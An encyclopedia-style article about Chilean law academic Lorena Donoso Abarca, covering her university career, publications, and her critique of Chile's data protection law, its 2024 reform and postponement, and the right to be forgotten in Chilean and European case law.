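# Lorena Donoso Abarca: Chilean law academic in data protection and informatics law

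## Education, university posts and public work

Lorena Donoso Abarca is a Chilean lawyer who teaches procedural law at the Universidad de Chile in Santiago, but she writes mostly about how the law should respond when companies, newspapers and public offices collect and circulate information about people. She has also arbitrated disputes over internet addresses, presided over a Chilean association for law and technology, advised ministries, and co-written two teaching texts for Chilean judges.

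### The field and its terms

Donoso's field is informatics law (*derecho informático*), the study of legal questions that computing raises, such as data protection, electronic documents and domain names. In *Derecho Informático*, Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez (2021) trace the name to Wilhelm Steinmüller, a professor who used the German word *Rechtsinformatik* for these matters at Regensburg in the 1970s. They distinguish informatics law from legal informatics (*informática jurídica*), which is lawyers' use of computing tools such as searchable collections of statutes and judgments, software that runs a law office, and programs that propose a decision to a judge. The university's research centre has used both names.

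Donoso and Carlos Reusser, who teaches information law at the Universidad Alberto Hurtado, argue that informatics law is a branch of law with its own principles, statutes, scholarship and case law, and a history of nearly half a century. They are answering some lawyers who see it as a passing phase in which the older branches catch up with new machines. Donoso had earlier sounded closer to those lawyers. In a 2016 interview with Padilla and Castelletti, two staff members of Chile's public defender's office, titled *Tenemos una ley de protección de datos que es la ley de la selva* ("We have a data protection law that is the law of the jungle"), she said that informatics law was a label for something that ought to disappear once the whole legal system had adapted. The two views are compatible, since a field may exist now and dissolve later, but the emphasis shifted.

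Personal data are information about an identified or identifiable person. Informational self-determination is a person's power to control what others do with that information. In a companion text, *Protección de Datos Personales*, Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez (2021) credit the idea of informational self-determination to German law, especially the German Constitutional Court's 1983 ruling on the census. They also describe the problem data protection was meant to solve. Up to the early 1980s, people in countries like Chile could lose a loan, health insurance, a school place, a tenancy or a job because somebody had gathered data about them from many places and drawn a conclusion. Those affected could not find out who had made the decision or what information it was based on.

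Four rights answer that problem, and Spanish-speaking lawyers know them by the initials ARCO:

- Access is the right to learn what data somebody holds about you.
- Rectification is the right to have wrong data corrected.
- Cancellation is the right to have data deleted.
- Opposition is the right to object to a use of your data.

Chile's own data protection statute, Law 19.628, dates from 1999.

### Degrees

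Donoso has a law degree from the Universidad de Chile and a master's in informatics and law from the Universidad Complutense in Madrid. Padilla and Castelletti report that by 2016 she was also a doctoral candidate at the Complutense in the same subject. Biographical notes from 2021, 2022 and 2025 list no degree above the master's, and nothing suggests that she finished the doctorate. The 2025 note appears in *Inteligencia artificial aplicada a la justicia* (2025), the Universidad de Chile's programme for a short course on artificial intelligence in the courts. It lists Donoso as "Mg." and gives six of the other seven teachers a doctor's title.

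In 2025, Donoso Abarca submitted *La protección de datos personales en el ámbito comercial y financiero* for a master's in law in Chile, with a specialisation in private law. The piece, which the university classes as an "activity equivalent to a thesis", is about personal data under Chile's 2023 law on financial technology companies. Donoso already had a master's degree and more than twenty years of advisory practice, and was working towards this second degree in the general law of contracts and property rather than in technology.

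The notes don't give the years of Donoso's law degree, Madrid master's, directorship of the university's research centre or appointment as a domain-name arbitrator. They also don't name the ministries Donoso advised.

### The Centre

Donoso's role in founding the Universidad de Chile's Centro de Estudios en Derecho Informático (the Centre) is less clear than the notes suggest. The two teaching texts of 2021 describe her only as its former director. The publisher's sheet for *La protección de los datos personales en Chile* (Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez, 2022) calls her its "creator and director", and the 2025 course programme also calls her its "creator".

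The Centre began in October 1988 as the Centro de Computación e Informática Jurídica (a centre for computing and legal informatics), according to Pessó Stoulman (2012) in *Acerca del Centro de Estudios en Derecho Informático*, an editorial for the first issue of the Centre's journal. He calls it the first attempt by a Latin American law faculty to study how information technology was entering legal work, but he does not name a founder.

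These accounts can be reconciled in two ways: Donoso may have set up the 1988 body, or she may have turned an existing centre, whose name pointed to computers as a tool for lawyers, into one that studied the regulation of computing. The notes credit her with the Centre under its later name, which makes the second reading slightly more natural, but this is weak evidence. Pessó treats the 1988 body and the later Centre as one continuous institution, and he doesn't say when the name changed or who changed it.

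Donoso most likely held the directorship before 2012. Pessó, who signs as academic coordinator, lists the seven members of the 2012 team, including himself, and Donoso is not among them. By 2021 the notes refer to her directorship in the past tense.

She does not belong to the Centre today either. It is now called the Centro de Estudios en Derecho, Tecnología y Sociedad, and in May 2026 its staff page, the Universidad de Chile's *Academics*, listed four people: Daniel Álvarez Valenzuela, Alberto Cerda Silva, Rodrigo Moya García and Danielle Zaror Miralles. The first three were already on Pessó's list.

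### The Department of Procedural Law

Donoso's post is in a different part of the faculty, the Department of Procedural Law. The Universidad de Chile's *Cuenta Pública Departamentos, Centros e Instituto 2020* (2021), which covers 2020 and 2021, lists her there as an associate professor in the teaching category, with 12 hours a week. The teaching category is separate from the ordinary one, where the university also expects research. Her part-time hours were the most common in the department, where 17 of the 36 academics had 12 hours and six had the full 44. The department's list of publications for the two years has no entry under Donoso's name, which is unsurprising for a part-time teaching post.

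She helped run the department as one of seven elected members of its council. The Universidad de Chile's electoral roll for that year's council elections, *Claustro Definitivo Elecciones 2021* (2021), confirms the 12 hours and gives her vote half weight, as is normal for part-time staff with fewer than 22 hours.

Published descriptions of her rank conflict. The 2021 teaching texts and the 2022 book list her as an associate professor, while the 2025 course programme gives the next rank down, assistant professor. The faculty's records settle her rank up to 2023. The Universidad de Chile's *Cuenta Pública Departamentos, Centros e Instituto 2023* (2023) repeats the earlier entry, which lists her as an associate professor in the teaching category with 12 hours. The lower rank in the 2025 programme is more likely to be an error than a demotion.

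Donoso's courses in the department of procedure drew on her specialism in informatics law. In the second half of 2020 she taught an elective on evidence in civil cases, covering modern means of recording and the electronic signature. That December she also spoke on a student congress panel about handling court cases during the pandemic. In the first half of 2021 she led a thesis workshop, a course in which students prepare the dissertations they need to graduate, on the special investigative measures available under the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 treaty on cybercrime. A second workshop, on trials held by remote link, ran from the second half of 2022 to the first half of 2023.

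In that last semester she also taught an elective called Informática Jurídica, subtitled "interaction between law and technologies". Rodrigo Moya, one of the four academics now at the Centre, had taught it in 2020 and 2021. The Centre was first named after this subject, but the course belongs to the Department of Procedural Law, so a member of that department could take it over without a post at the Centre.

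These courses all deal with proof. A court that receives a signed electronic file, a video or data from a seized computer has to decide whether it is genuine, whether someone obtained it lawfully, and how much weight to give it. *Derecho Informático* has a chapter on these questions that covers drone footage, connected household devices and camera surveillance. In 2025 Donoso taught one session of the course on artificial intelligence in the courts.

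### Work outside the university

Donoso helped found the Instituto Chileno de Derecho y Tecnologías (ICDT), an association for law and technology, and was its first president, according to the 2025 programme. She was president in 2016, when Padilla and Castelletti interviewed her. By 2021 she was a member of its council, and the publisher's 2022 sheet still lists her in that role. Her co-author Reusser also sat on the council.

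She is also an arbitrator for NIC Chile, the registry for internet addresses ending in .cl. When two parties claim the same address, an arbitrator decides which of them may have it. All the biographical notes since 2021 mention this work, but none names a case she decided.

Padilla and Castelletti write that Donoso had advised several ministries on matters such as data protection, transparency and electronic networks. According to the 2025 programme, she has advised public and private institutions on telecommunications law for more than twenty years. Neither description specifies whether she drafted bills, wrote opinions or attended meetings. In the interview, Donoso gave one concrete example of an exchange with a public body. She recalled telling people in the judiciary that she welcomed the new electronic court file, so long as nobody used it to build a register of people's court histories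 like Dicom, Chile's commercial register of debtors. She presents this as a warning given in conversation and doesn't say that the courts had hired her.

The two 2021 texts for the Academia Judicial, which trains Chile's judges, are numbers 31 and 32 in its series of teaching materials. Donoso and Reusser wrote the one on data protection, mainly for members of the judiciary's senior career grades, the *escalafón primario*. They illustrate the rules with real cases from Chile and abroad, and comment on whether the courts applied the law correctly in some of them. They warn that lawyers cannot always grasp the technical side, and that judges will often need scientists' help to understand the facts.

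### Publications

By 2016 Donoso had, on Padilla and Castelletti's count, dozens of academic publications on data protection, transparency, electronic networks and other subjects. Four later works carry most of the weight for a reader who wants her considered views:

- *Derecho Informático* (2021, with Reusser) is the broader of the two judicial texts. Its seven chapters run from general principles through data protection, computer crime, electronic signatures and evidence to electronic contracts and technology at work.
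- *Protección de Datos Personales* (2021, with Reusser) covers one subject in nine chapters, among them chapters on international standards, the Chilean statute, the state's own use of data and automation. It includes a section on the right to be forgotten, a claim to have past information about oneself erased or made harder to find.
- *La protección de los datos personales en Chile* (2022, with Reusser) is a book of 224 pages for the general legal market.
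- *La protección de datos personales en el ámbito comercial y financiero* (2025) is the work for the second master's degree, and the only one of the four that Donoso wrote alone. Much of it concerns the purpose principle, the rule that personal data may serve only the purpose for which someone collected them, subject to legal exceptions.

Both judicial texts are dated 2021 on the title page, but their registration numbers begin with 2022, so citations may use either year. The second text and the 2022 book are probably closely related. The publisher's summary of the book repeats the summary of the judicial text almost word for word, including the remark that the 1999 statute had fallen behind technology and international standards. Counting them as two independent statements of Donoso's position would be a mistake. Reusser co-wrote both, as well as *Derecho Informático*, so the only sources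 that give Donoso's views alone are the 2016 interview and the 2025 thesis work.

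## Why Donoso called Chile's data protection law inadequate

Donoso mainly criticizes Law 19.628 for its lack of enforcement. She accepts the principles Congress wrote into the statute in 1999 but argues that no public body enforced them, so wrong, outdated or stolen data still determined who got a job, a loan or an insurance policy. She put this most bluntly in a 2016 interview with Padilla and Castelletti, calling the statute "the law of the jungle". Congress has since rewritten it through Law 21.719, and in November 2026 voted to postpone the new version until October 2027.

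### What the 1999 text requires

The 1999 text covers companies and public bodies alike. Its main rules are short:

- Anyone who processes personal data needs a statute that allows it or the person's written consent (Article 4). Several kinds of data taken from public sources are exempt.
- Holders must respect the purpose principle, again with an exception for public sources, and keep data accurate and up to date (Article 9). Lawyers call the duty of accuracy the principle of data quality.
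- Sensitive data, such as a person's beliefs, sexual life or state of health, are off limits without a statute, consent, or a health benefit that depends on them (Article 10).
- People have rights of access and rectification, and of cancellation once an entry has expired (Article 12).

A separate title of the law covers data about debts and limits how long anyone may circulate it. Donoso suspects that legislators passed the law for the sake of this title. She told Padilla and Castelletti that they had done little more than list some principles and regulate the market in commercial and banking data, to make Chile look less risky to lenders.

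### Principles that nobody enforces

Donoso's argument starts from data quality. The law requires it, but nobody checks the quality of the data people put online. Someone who holds bad data therefore faces no consequences, and anyone who buys or copies the data also gets the errors and bases decisions on them.

Donoso said that Fonasa, the public health insurer, had a database with no security rules and few quality rules, and that anyone could take the information and use it however they liked. Banks, she said, bought outdated data from people who had stolen it, and wanted the law fixed because they were lending to people already too deep in debt to pay. The Santiago Chamber of Commerce, which owns the country's bulletin of unpaid debts, had told her it was begging the government for regulation. The OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, had been asking Chile to fix the law since the country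 joined. She said three governments in a row had responded with bills they had no intention of passing.

Donoso was speaking from memory and offered no documents as evidence of the trade in stolen data. The charge that politicians were stalling has better support. *Reflexiones Sobre el Uso y Abuso de los Datos Personales en Chile* (Arrieta Cortés, Baytelman and colleagues, 2011) had described the same paralysis five years earlier. Its coordinator, Raúl Arrieta Cortés, searched the library of Congress for pending bills and found about twenty under "data protection" and more than thirty under "private life". He wrote that nothing had come of the debate in ten years.

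Almost nobody checks whether organizations comply with Law 19.628. Since 2009 the Consejo para la Transparencia, Chile's freedom of information authority, has been responsible for monitoring public bodies' compliance, but it cannot fine them for violations and has no authority over private companies.

### Whether the statute had sanctions

Donoso also said in the interview that the law "does not establish sanctions", which is wrong if taken literally. Under Article 16, a person whose request a data holder refuses, or leaves unanswered for two working days, can go to a civil judge. If the judge agrees, the court may fine the holder one to ten UTM, or ten to fifty UTM if the case concerns the rules on debts. The UTM is a tax unit that rises with inflation and is worth about 70,000 pesos in 2026. A holder who then delays complying risks a further fine of two to fifty UTM, and the judge may suspend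 the head of a public body from office for up to fifteen days. Article 23 adds compensation for financial and moral harm. Donoso evidently knew all this, because the manual that Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez wrote for judges in 2021 has one section on the court action and another on the statute's system of infringements.

Elsewhere in the same interview she makes a more careful claim, that the statute lacked the enforcement mechanisms its principles needed. This claim holds up, because the fines are low and the procedure starts only when the injured person sues. The ordinary fine tops out at about 700,000 pesos and the highest at about 3.5 million, which a bank or an insurer can treat as a running cost. To sue, people have to know who holds their data, and Donoso's complaint about the data trade is that they don't. Holders obtain data from one another without asking the person concerned,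 so the victim sees only a refused loan. Article 16 provides a remedy, but most of the people it was meant for had no way to use it.

### Court records as a screening tool

The commercial reuse of court records can harm people even when every entry is true. Donoso welcomed the electronic court file but feared how others would use its data. Courts open their databases so that the public can follow cases. A company copies the records in bulk, sorts them by RUT (the identity number every Chilean uses for ordinary transactions) and sells the result to anyone vetting an applicant. Donoso predicted that half the population would be unable to find work, and that the other half would have their children rejected by schools or be refused insurance.

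That is an exaggeration, but the first stage already existed. She described websites where entering a person's RUT brought up every case they had been involved in, even if they had only been accused. Visitors had to pay to learn the person's role. She thought most would see the list, become suspicious and look no further. An employer with fifty applicants has little reason to pay when it can consider someone else.

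The principle of data quality is little help here, since the list may be accurate. Article 9 lifts the purpose principle for data from sources open to the public, so opening the court database weakens the rule that would have restrained the reseller. Courts collect names to decide disputes, not to grade job applicants. This exception is a more serious fault than the missing enforcement Donoso blames, because even a diligent regulator might have found little in the purpose principle to enforce in this case. She does note that the reseller could also try to avoid the statute by claiming the protection of press law, since the statute does not apply to data processed to inform the public.

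### The officer on the wanted list

Donoso's other example was a simple mistake. A department head in the Policía de Investigaciones, Chile's detective police, was leaving on holiday with his family when colleagues told him there was a warrant for his arrest. He had given a civilian employee the list of people with pending warrants. She had swapped the columns for fugitive and pursuer while entering it, so the database listed him as a fugitive.

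No one had acted in bad faith, and a heavier fine would probably not have prevented the mistake. Finding out in time saved the officer, and he found out because he worked in the building. Donoso argues that everyone needs a reliable way to find out. A right to correct data is of little use without a right to see them, because people don't ask to correct an entry they don't know exists. She said Chilean databases contained "500,000" such mistakes, a figure of speech, and mentioned children listed under the wrong father and dead people still listed as alive in the civil registry.

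If the police had already sent the list to border posts, correcting the original would have left the copies wrong. Donoso notes that data protection laws generally require a holder to warn everyone to whom it sent the bad data, and Article 12 of the Chilean statute includes that duty. However, Article 15 lets public bodies refuse access where it would hamper their supervisory work or breach official secrecy, so an ordinary citizen who suspected a mistaken warrant might have asked and got no answer.

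### Health data

Donoso had criticised the statute on narrower grounds before the interview, in a chapter on the abusive processing of health data published in March 2011 in the volume by Arrieta Cortés and colleagues. Her main example is a lawyer who noticed that a pharmacy's computer showed which illnesses she was being treated for under AUGE, the state's scheme of guaranteed care. The case was reported on television, and the health authority issued a ruling on it.

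Donoso thought other, less visible exchanges were just as serious. People who take out long loans usually have to buy insurance that pays off the debt if they die, and they declare their illnesses to get it. Lenders and insurers then share that information. Employers may not see a worker's diagnosis, but their attendance records show who is ill and when. Schools hold the same kind of record on pupils.

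Donoso found a problem in the law's definition of sensitive data. The 1999 text includes "physical or psychological states of health", but a DNA test reveals a predisposition, which is not yet a state of health. On a strict reading, the stronger protection for sensitive data might not apply to it. Donoso argued that the statute's list is only a set of examples, and that a judge could treat genetic data as sensitive because its misuse would threaten the same basic rights. But she did not want protection to depend on which judge heard the case, so she asked Congress to extend the definition to health information in general, citing the precautionary principle.

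In her 2011 chapter, Donoso treated the statute as a working law with a gap, and showed how a court could fill it. She was harsher in a 2016 interview, saying that in Chile "there is nothing". The two positions are consistent if the chapter is read as advice on what the rules mean and the interview as a judgement on what happens when nobody applies them. The chapter is the more reliable description of the legal texts.

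### The manual for judges

A constitutional reform made data protection a fundamental right in 2018, but the statute had barely changed when Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez wrote their 2021 manual. They also point out that in 1999 a company generally had to get information about you by asking you or someone who knew you. Now search engines, automated programs and sensors in objects and public places collect it without asking, and the people who run them can predict your behaviour and try to steer it. A statute that relies on consent and individual requests works poorly when people don't notice the collection.

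Donoso and Reusser also separate data protection from privacy, whereas the official subject of Law 19.628 is the "protection of private life". The American idea of privacy began in 1890 as a right to be let alone, which two Boston lawyers based on property law after newspapers had pestered one of them. Donoso and Reusser argue that the term has no strict legal content in Chile, and that it spread there largely because websites translated the American phrase "privacy policy". They start instead from the harm people suffer when others use data about them to make decisions. In the court-records example, a judgment read out in open court is not private, so a law that protects only private life does little for someone whom an employer rejects because of that judgment.

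The manual treats the European Union's data protection regulation as the de facto standard for interpreting Chilean law. It also discusses four changes under debate at the time: a supervisory authority, a right to move one's data from one company to another, a duty to report security breaches, and a new system of penalties. All four are now in Law 21.719. The bill was already in progress when the manual was written, so this overlap doesn't show that the manual influenced Congress.

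### Financial data

In the piece she submitted in 2025, Donoso Abarca applies the purpose principle to fintech, an industry that depends on personal data. The Fintech Law, *Ley Núm. 21.521* (2023), regulates companies that provide financial services by technological means and includes the proper safeguarding of data among its principles. It also creates an open finance system, in which banks share a customer's data with other providers if the customer agrees. If someone lets an app read their bank transactions to find them a cheaper loan, the purpose principle should stop the app from using the same transactions to sell them insurance.

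Donoso asks whether the Fintech Law adds anything to the general rules on personal data, and how to reconcile those rules with what the industry and its regulator need to know. She also discusses bank secrecy. Chilean banking law keeps deposits secret from everyone except the customer and people the customer authorises. Other dealings, such as loans, fall under a looser duty of reserve, which lets a bank disclose them to someone with a legitimate interest. Open finance makes both duties harder to maintain. In her abstract, Donoso raises these questions without answering them, although she accepts from the start that personal data are an essential input for the industry.

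In a note on open finance, ABIF (2025), the Chilean banking association, argued that customers will struggle to check in real time whether a provider is keeping to the purpose principle, and that supervision will come only after the damage is done. Banks have a commercial reason to say so, since open finance obliges them to give customers' data to their competitors. But the argument closely resembles Donoso's argument from 2016 that a principle protects nobody if the person concerned can't see a breach and the authority acts only afterwards.

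### What Law 21.719 changes

The reform, *Ley Núm. 21.719* (Diario Oficial, 13 December 2024), addresses most of these complaints, some more fully than others.

| Complaint | 1999 text | After Law 21.719 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody checks compliance | The injured person sues in a civil court | A Personal Data Protection Agency supervises holders and can punish them |
| Penalties are too weak | Fines of up to 50 UTM | Fines of up to 20,000 UTM |
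| "States of health" is too narrow | Judges must stretch the definition | Sensitive data include all data relating to health and a person's biological profile |
| Data escape through press law | Exemption for informing the public | The exemption stays, but media outlets must comply when they process data for other ends |

The data protection agency matters more than any other item in the table. *Los avances que traerá la nueva Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2025), a leaflet from ANCI, the national cybersecurity agency, lists supervision and sanctions among the data protection agency's powers. An inspector who can open a case without waiting for a victim to sue removes the obstacle that made Article 16 so hard to use. The top fine, which Diario Financiero (2026) puts at about 1,400 million pesos, is 400 times the old maximum.

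Courts remain important under the new system, but their work changes. Academia Judicial's *El Nuevo Sistema de Protección de los Datos Personales* (2026), a book for judges, pays particular attention to where the agency's powers end and the courts' begin, and to how judges should review the agency's decisions.

The reform only partly solves the court-records problem. The amended *Ley 19.628 sobre protección de los datos personales* still does not cover data processing done in the exercise of free expression. A website that sells case histories by RUT could try to use this as a defence, but it would have to persuade the agency or a court that it was informing the public and not running a vetting service.

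The reform created a new difficulty for finance by adding a person's socio-economic situation to the list of sensitive data. FinteChile (2025), the industry's association, objected that most of its members depend on such data to assess credit risk, find customers and tailor products. It also asked whether the term covers a salary combined with an address, or a credit history combined with years of schooling. The article on ordinary data allows companies to process information about debts without consent, and expressly includes the debtor's socio-economic situation, but the article on sensitive data has no matching permission. Lenders may therefore disagree about whether they can use this data without consent, depending on which article they read.

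### The postponement

Law 21.719 was due to take effect on 1 December 2026, but the agency was not ready. Its governing council should have started work on 1 June, six months earlier, to issue instructions and decide how inspections would work before it began imposing fines. Diario Financiero reported in May that objections to the nominees were holding up the appointments. The attempt to appoint them then failed. In *La insoportable levedad de los nombramientos* (2026), an El Mostrador columnist blamed those who had tried to impose names without any guarantee of cross-party balance, and listed the failure among the reasons for the delay.

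At the end of August the government sent the Senate a bill to postpone the law's start to 1 December 2027. The bill also proposed a council of five members instead of three. Carey's law firm briefing, *Government submits bill postponing by one year the entry into force* (2026), gives the official reasons for the delay as gradual implementation and time to set up the agency. According to Guerrero's *Nueva Ley de Protección de Datos* (2026), the bill also adjusted the penalties for the first year. The Senate's constitution committee backed the postponement unanimously in October. The Senate's news service (2026) stressed that the duties would not change, and that companies and public bodies needed time to adapt.

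Businesses also had a practical argument. Kenneth Daniels, who runs the security company Widefense, told 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026) that compliance is one more layer for a large company but a burden disproportionate to a small company's means. He added that companies would waste the extra time if they did not use it to find their weak points. Daniels sells the services these companies would need, but his point about size is fair.

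Marcelo Drago, a former head of the Consejo para la Transparencia, opposed delaying the law by a full year. In an interview reported in Cooperativa's *Expresidente del CPLT criticó eventual postergación de un año* (2026), he said that any delay should last at most six months and serve only to install the agency. Companies had already had almost two years to prepare, so they had a weak case for another year. The missing agency was a better reason for delay, although politicians were responsible for its absence. By Donoso's 2016 reasoning, a law that took effect without a supervisor would have repeated the central mistake of the 1999 law.

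CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto que posterga hasta octubre de 2027* (2026) reported that the proposed date moved forward to October 2027 in the Senate. By 18 November both chambers had approved 15 October 2027, a delay of ten and a half months. El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026) described the bill as ready to become law, with a provision for appointing the councillors early so that the agency can publish its criteria before the start date. A Chilean who finds a false entry in a company's files before October 2027 must still take the company to a civil court, as in 1999.

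## Forgetting, press freedom and responsibility for online content

The right to be forgotten concerns old information that can do harm even when it is true. For example, an employer who searches for a man's name may still find a report of his arrest after he has served his sentence and cleared his criminal record. When Padilla and Castelletti asked Donoso in 2016 about a proposal in Congress to legislate on that right alone, she called it childish. She did not object to its aim, and later in the interview she accepted it as a first step, but she thought it did not address the causes of the problem.

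### The argument against a separate statute

Donoso reasons in five steps:

1. The law already contains agreed ways of forgetting. Limitation periods stop old prosecutions, amnesties cancel offences, offenders can have their criminal records cleared, and bankruptcy gives people a fresh start. All of them keep the peace by letting people move on.
2. The internet defeats these arrangements, because each search for a name ties the person to the old event again.
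3. True erasure is impossible once strangers have copied the information.
4. Society must therefore agree to act as if it had forgotten, and decide which blocks on access will produce that effect.
5. A statute that merely announces a right to be forgotten builds none of those blocks. It treats the fever and leaves the infection.

She called the result she wanted a "technological amnesty". The weak point in her argument is extending limitation periods and amnesties to the internet. These bind the state by stopping prosecutors, but they never stopped a neighbour from remembering or a newspaper from reprinting an old story. Extending them to the internet restricts what private people may publish or find, which needs a separate justification.

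Donoso's alternative was much broader than the bill. She wanted the constitution to protect the public's right to be informed as well as the right to speak, since in her reading it protected only the media owner's right to say what he liked. She wanted press law to impose heavier consequences for mistakes, because an outlet could ruin someone's reputation and settle the matter with a short correction. She also wanted rules for the sources of information about criminal cases, such as prosecutors and the police. The region's judiciaries had already agreed on a set, the Heredia principles, and she thought Chile should write them into its statutes. Her diagnosis was better than the bill's, but Congress was unlikely to pass all of these changes when even data protection reform had stalled.

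### Four tests for publishing

Forgetting and press freedom collide, in Donoso's view, mainly when the media ignore four tests that they should apply before publishing:

- Relevance: the fact helps people form an opinion.
- Quality: the report is good enough, and timely enough, for people to understand what is happening.
- Proportionality: the report contains what people can make sense of at that stage of events, and doesn't throw in everything at once.
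- Balancing of rights: publication does more good than harm.

She gives the example of a legislator who sends phone messages during a session. Messages about his sexual orientation fail the test of relevance because they have no bearing on his work, but a message asking the owner of Corpesca, a fishing company, how to vote easily passes.

Donoso doesn't take the example further, but the other tests matter too. To meet the standard of quality, a newspaper would have to report how the legislator voted and whether anyone had charged him with an offence. To meet the proportionality test, it would have to leave out the other contents of his phone. In the balancing test, the voters' interest in knowing who was directing his vote would outweigh the damage to his reputation. Donoso complained that Chilean crime reporting regularly failed the quality test. She said that reports didn't mention what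 stage a case had reached, and that viewers who watched police put a suspect into a car often never heard of the case again.

All four tests apply when a report is published. A report of an arrest can pass them all and still keep someone out of work twelve years later, so somebody has to apply them again.

### Automatic deletion and correction at the source

Donoso rejected the idea that information should disappear after a fixed number of years, citing missing persons. If a child vanished ten years ago, she argued, the photograph and the last known sighting must stay online because someone may still recognise the child. She concluded that forgetting cannot be universal and that each case needs its own balancing.

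This case-by-case approach is hard to reconcile with her own model. Limitation periods work because they expire after a fixed time, without anyone having to decide whether a particular theft should be forgotten. A technological amnesty granted case by case would be slower and more expensive than the legal kind. The missing child could equally well be an exception to a fixed period.

She also insisted that correction must start at the original source, and she wanted to extend to news the existing duty to warn everyone who received bad data. A single surviving copy is enough to identify the person again. She mentioned a woman whose name was linked to the Spiniak case, a child sexual abuse scandal of the early 2000s, and who is labelled again whenever someone looks her up. In a full correction cycle, the source would delete the item, the search engine would drop it, the tags would disappear,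 and all recipients would be notified.

This works for a company that has sold a list to three banks, but a newspaper doesn't know who copied its story. Donoso partly conceded this when she praised Proyecto Inocentes, the public defender's website about people wrongly accused of crimes. She said the old stories may survive elsewhere, but readers at least have somewhere to check them.

### Media ombudsmen

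Donoso proposed that independent media ombudsmen apply the four tests, because it would be censorship for the state to do so. They would hear complaints from the public and the outlet's side, then decide whether the outlet had to correct the story or report it again. The media would pay for the ombudsmen, who would be appointed on professional merit, without the party quotas that govern many Chilean appointments.

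Donoso had met two ombudsmen, one from the BBC and one from Japan. The BBC ombudsman told her that an item went through five panels, including one on criminal matters and one on reputational risk, and then through him, all on the same day. The Japanese ombudsman said his institution was created after two disasters. In the first, an outlet reported lead in a toy, and the manager responsible killed himself a week before tests showed that a resentful employee had contaminated one batch. In the second, another outlet illustrated a story about the rape of a girl with archive pictures of men under arrest, and people in the men's town attacked them. Japan had its ombudsmen in place within three months, he said. These details are second-hand, since Donoso was retelling conversations.

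The closest thing Chile had to such ombudsmen was Conar, the advertising industry's self-regulation council, which Donoso said did as it pleased because no law backed it. Her ombudsmen would therefore need legal force, along with funding from the media and independence from both the state and the media. She didn't explain what would happen if an outlet refused to comply. The ombudsmen also wouldn't cover individuals who post on Facebook, such as someone who shares a neighbour's photograph, although Facebook was the source that worried her most. She said Chileans believed what they saw there over what they read in newspapers.

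### Whether a search engine is like a road owner

Donoso held whoever publishes the content responsible. She compared Google to the owner of a road, who is not responsible for the cars on it or for what they carry. If an author leaves a page up with somebody's name on it, Google will keep finding it, so she argued that the law should make the author take it down. She said companies that supply the infrastructure should be immune as long as they stay neutral, because making them liable would turn them into censors.

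The EU Court of Justice had rejected this view two years earlier, in the Google Spain ruling of 13 May 2014. Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez describe the case at length in their 2021 manual on data protection. In 1998 the Spanish newspaper *La Vanguardia* ran two notices about the auction of property seized from a lawyer, Mario Costeja, for social security debts. In 2009 he found that a Google search for his name still brought them up. The newspaper refused to remove them because they were true and a ministry had ordered their publication. Spain's data protection agency took no action against the newspaper but ordered Google to drop the results. Google challenged the order in court, and the Spanish court referred the questions of European law to the Court of Justice.

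The Court of Justice held that a search engine processes personal data when it collects pages, extracts and stores their contents, indexes them and presents a list of results. Google is responsible for this processing because it decides why and how to do it. A list of results for a person's name also creates something new, a profile of scattered facts that an ordinary reader could hardly have put together, and it can intrude on the person's life more than any single page in it. Google therefore had to consider requests to remove such links even if the pages themselves were lawful. The right to removal has limits. For example, a person's role in public life may give the public a stronger claim to the information.

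Donoso was right that Google did not write the notices, but the court held it responsible for the list, not for writing them. The comparison with a road fails because a search engine gathers material linked to a person's name and shows it to anyone who searches for that name, which a road does not do.

The ruling also conflicts with her demand that correction start at the source. The court did not make people go to the publisher first, because other sites may have copied the page, the publisher may be outside EU law, or the exemption for journalism may cover it. Donoso also points out that pages get copied, but she draws the opposite conclusion. Her rule would not help Costeja, since his source had published lawfully and refused his request. In their companion manual on informatics law, Donoso Abarca and Reusser Monsálvez write that links between pages blur responsibility for the pages' content,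 and that people can publish anonymously. The owner whom Donoso wanted to hold to account may therefore be hard to find.

Her worry about censorship is harder to dismiss, because under the European rule a private company first decides what the public can easily find, and it has little reason to defend somebody else's article. If the company refuses a request, Europeans can complain to a data protection authority, but Chileans will have no such authority until the new agency starts work.

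### Chilean rulings on old news

Before the interview, Chilean lawyers were already debating whether Law 19.628 contained a right to be forgotten. In *Eliminación de datos personales en internet*, Muñoz Massouh (2015) examined that question and how courts in Chile and abroad treated online press archives.

The main Chilean case is the Corte Suprema's *CS. Rol N° 22243 2015* (2016), decided in January of that year. A former police major wanted *El Mercurio* to remove from search engines a 2004 report that a judge had charged him in the Spiniak case with sexually abusing minors. The court acknowledged that no statute dealt expressly with the matter, but it cited rules for clearing criminal records and expiring old banking data, and concluded that Chilean law had been moving towards forgetting all along. More than ten years had passed, long enough for the limitation period on most of the gravest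 crimes to run out. The court ordered the newspaper to delete the digital record within three days.

This is very close to Donoso's argument from existing institutions, and the court even shared her idea of forgetting by agreement. It said the story could continue to exist as long as search engines stopped showing it automatically. But the order went further than that reasoning required, since the newspaper could have hidden the page from search engines and kept it in its archive.

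The dissenting judge, Sandoval, also rightly pointed out that counting from the 2004 article made the matter look older than it was. The man was convicted in 2011 and finished his sentence only in 2013.

Pica, in *El derecho fundamental al olvido en la web y el sistema constitucional*, reads the court's judgment as recognising a right to be forgotten in Chile's constitutional system. But Marrey Moncau, in *Causa nº 22243/2015 (Apelación). Resolución nº 36142 of Corte Suprema*, treats it as a case about rehabilitating offenders that had little to do with data protection. Marrey Moncau's reading fits the reasoning better, because the court relied mainly on honour, private life and the offender's return to society.

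Later panels were less receptive. In the Corte Suprema's *Daneri/Google Chile Limitada* (2023), a man convicted of human trafficking in 2013, who had served his sentence and cleared his record, asked Google Chile to remove news about the case. The court refused to order deletion, saying that Chilean law contained no right to be forgotten and that press law treats crimes as matters of public interest. It made no order against Google, the company he had sued, but found that *El Mercurio* and Megamedia had harmed his honour by telling only part of the story, and ordered them to update it with his current legal situation.

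An update fits Donoso's standard of quality and puts the duty on the publisher, as she wanted. It helps a man less if a prospective employer reads only the headline in a list of search results. The court had quoted a Spanish author's suggestion that hiding an old story from search engines may be the right remedy for a private person, but it didn't explain why it went no further than an update.

### Reusser and the manual

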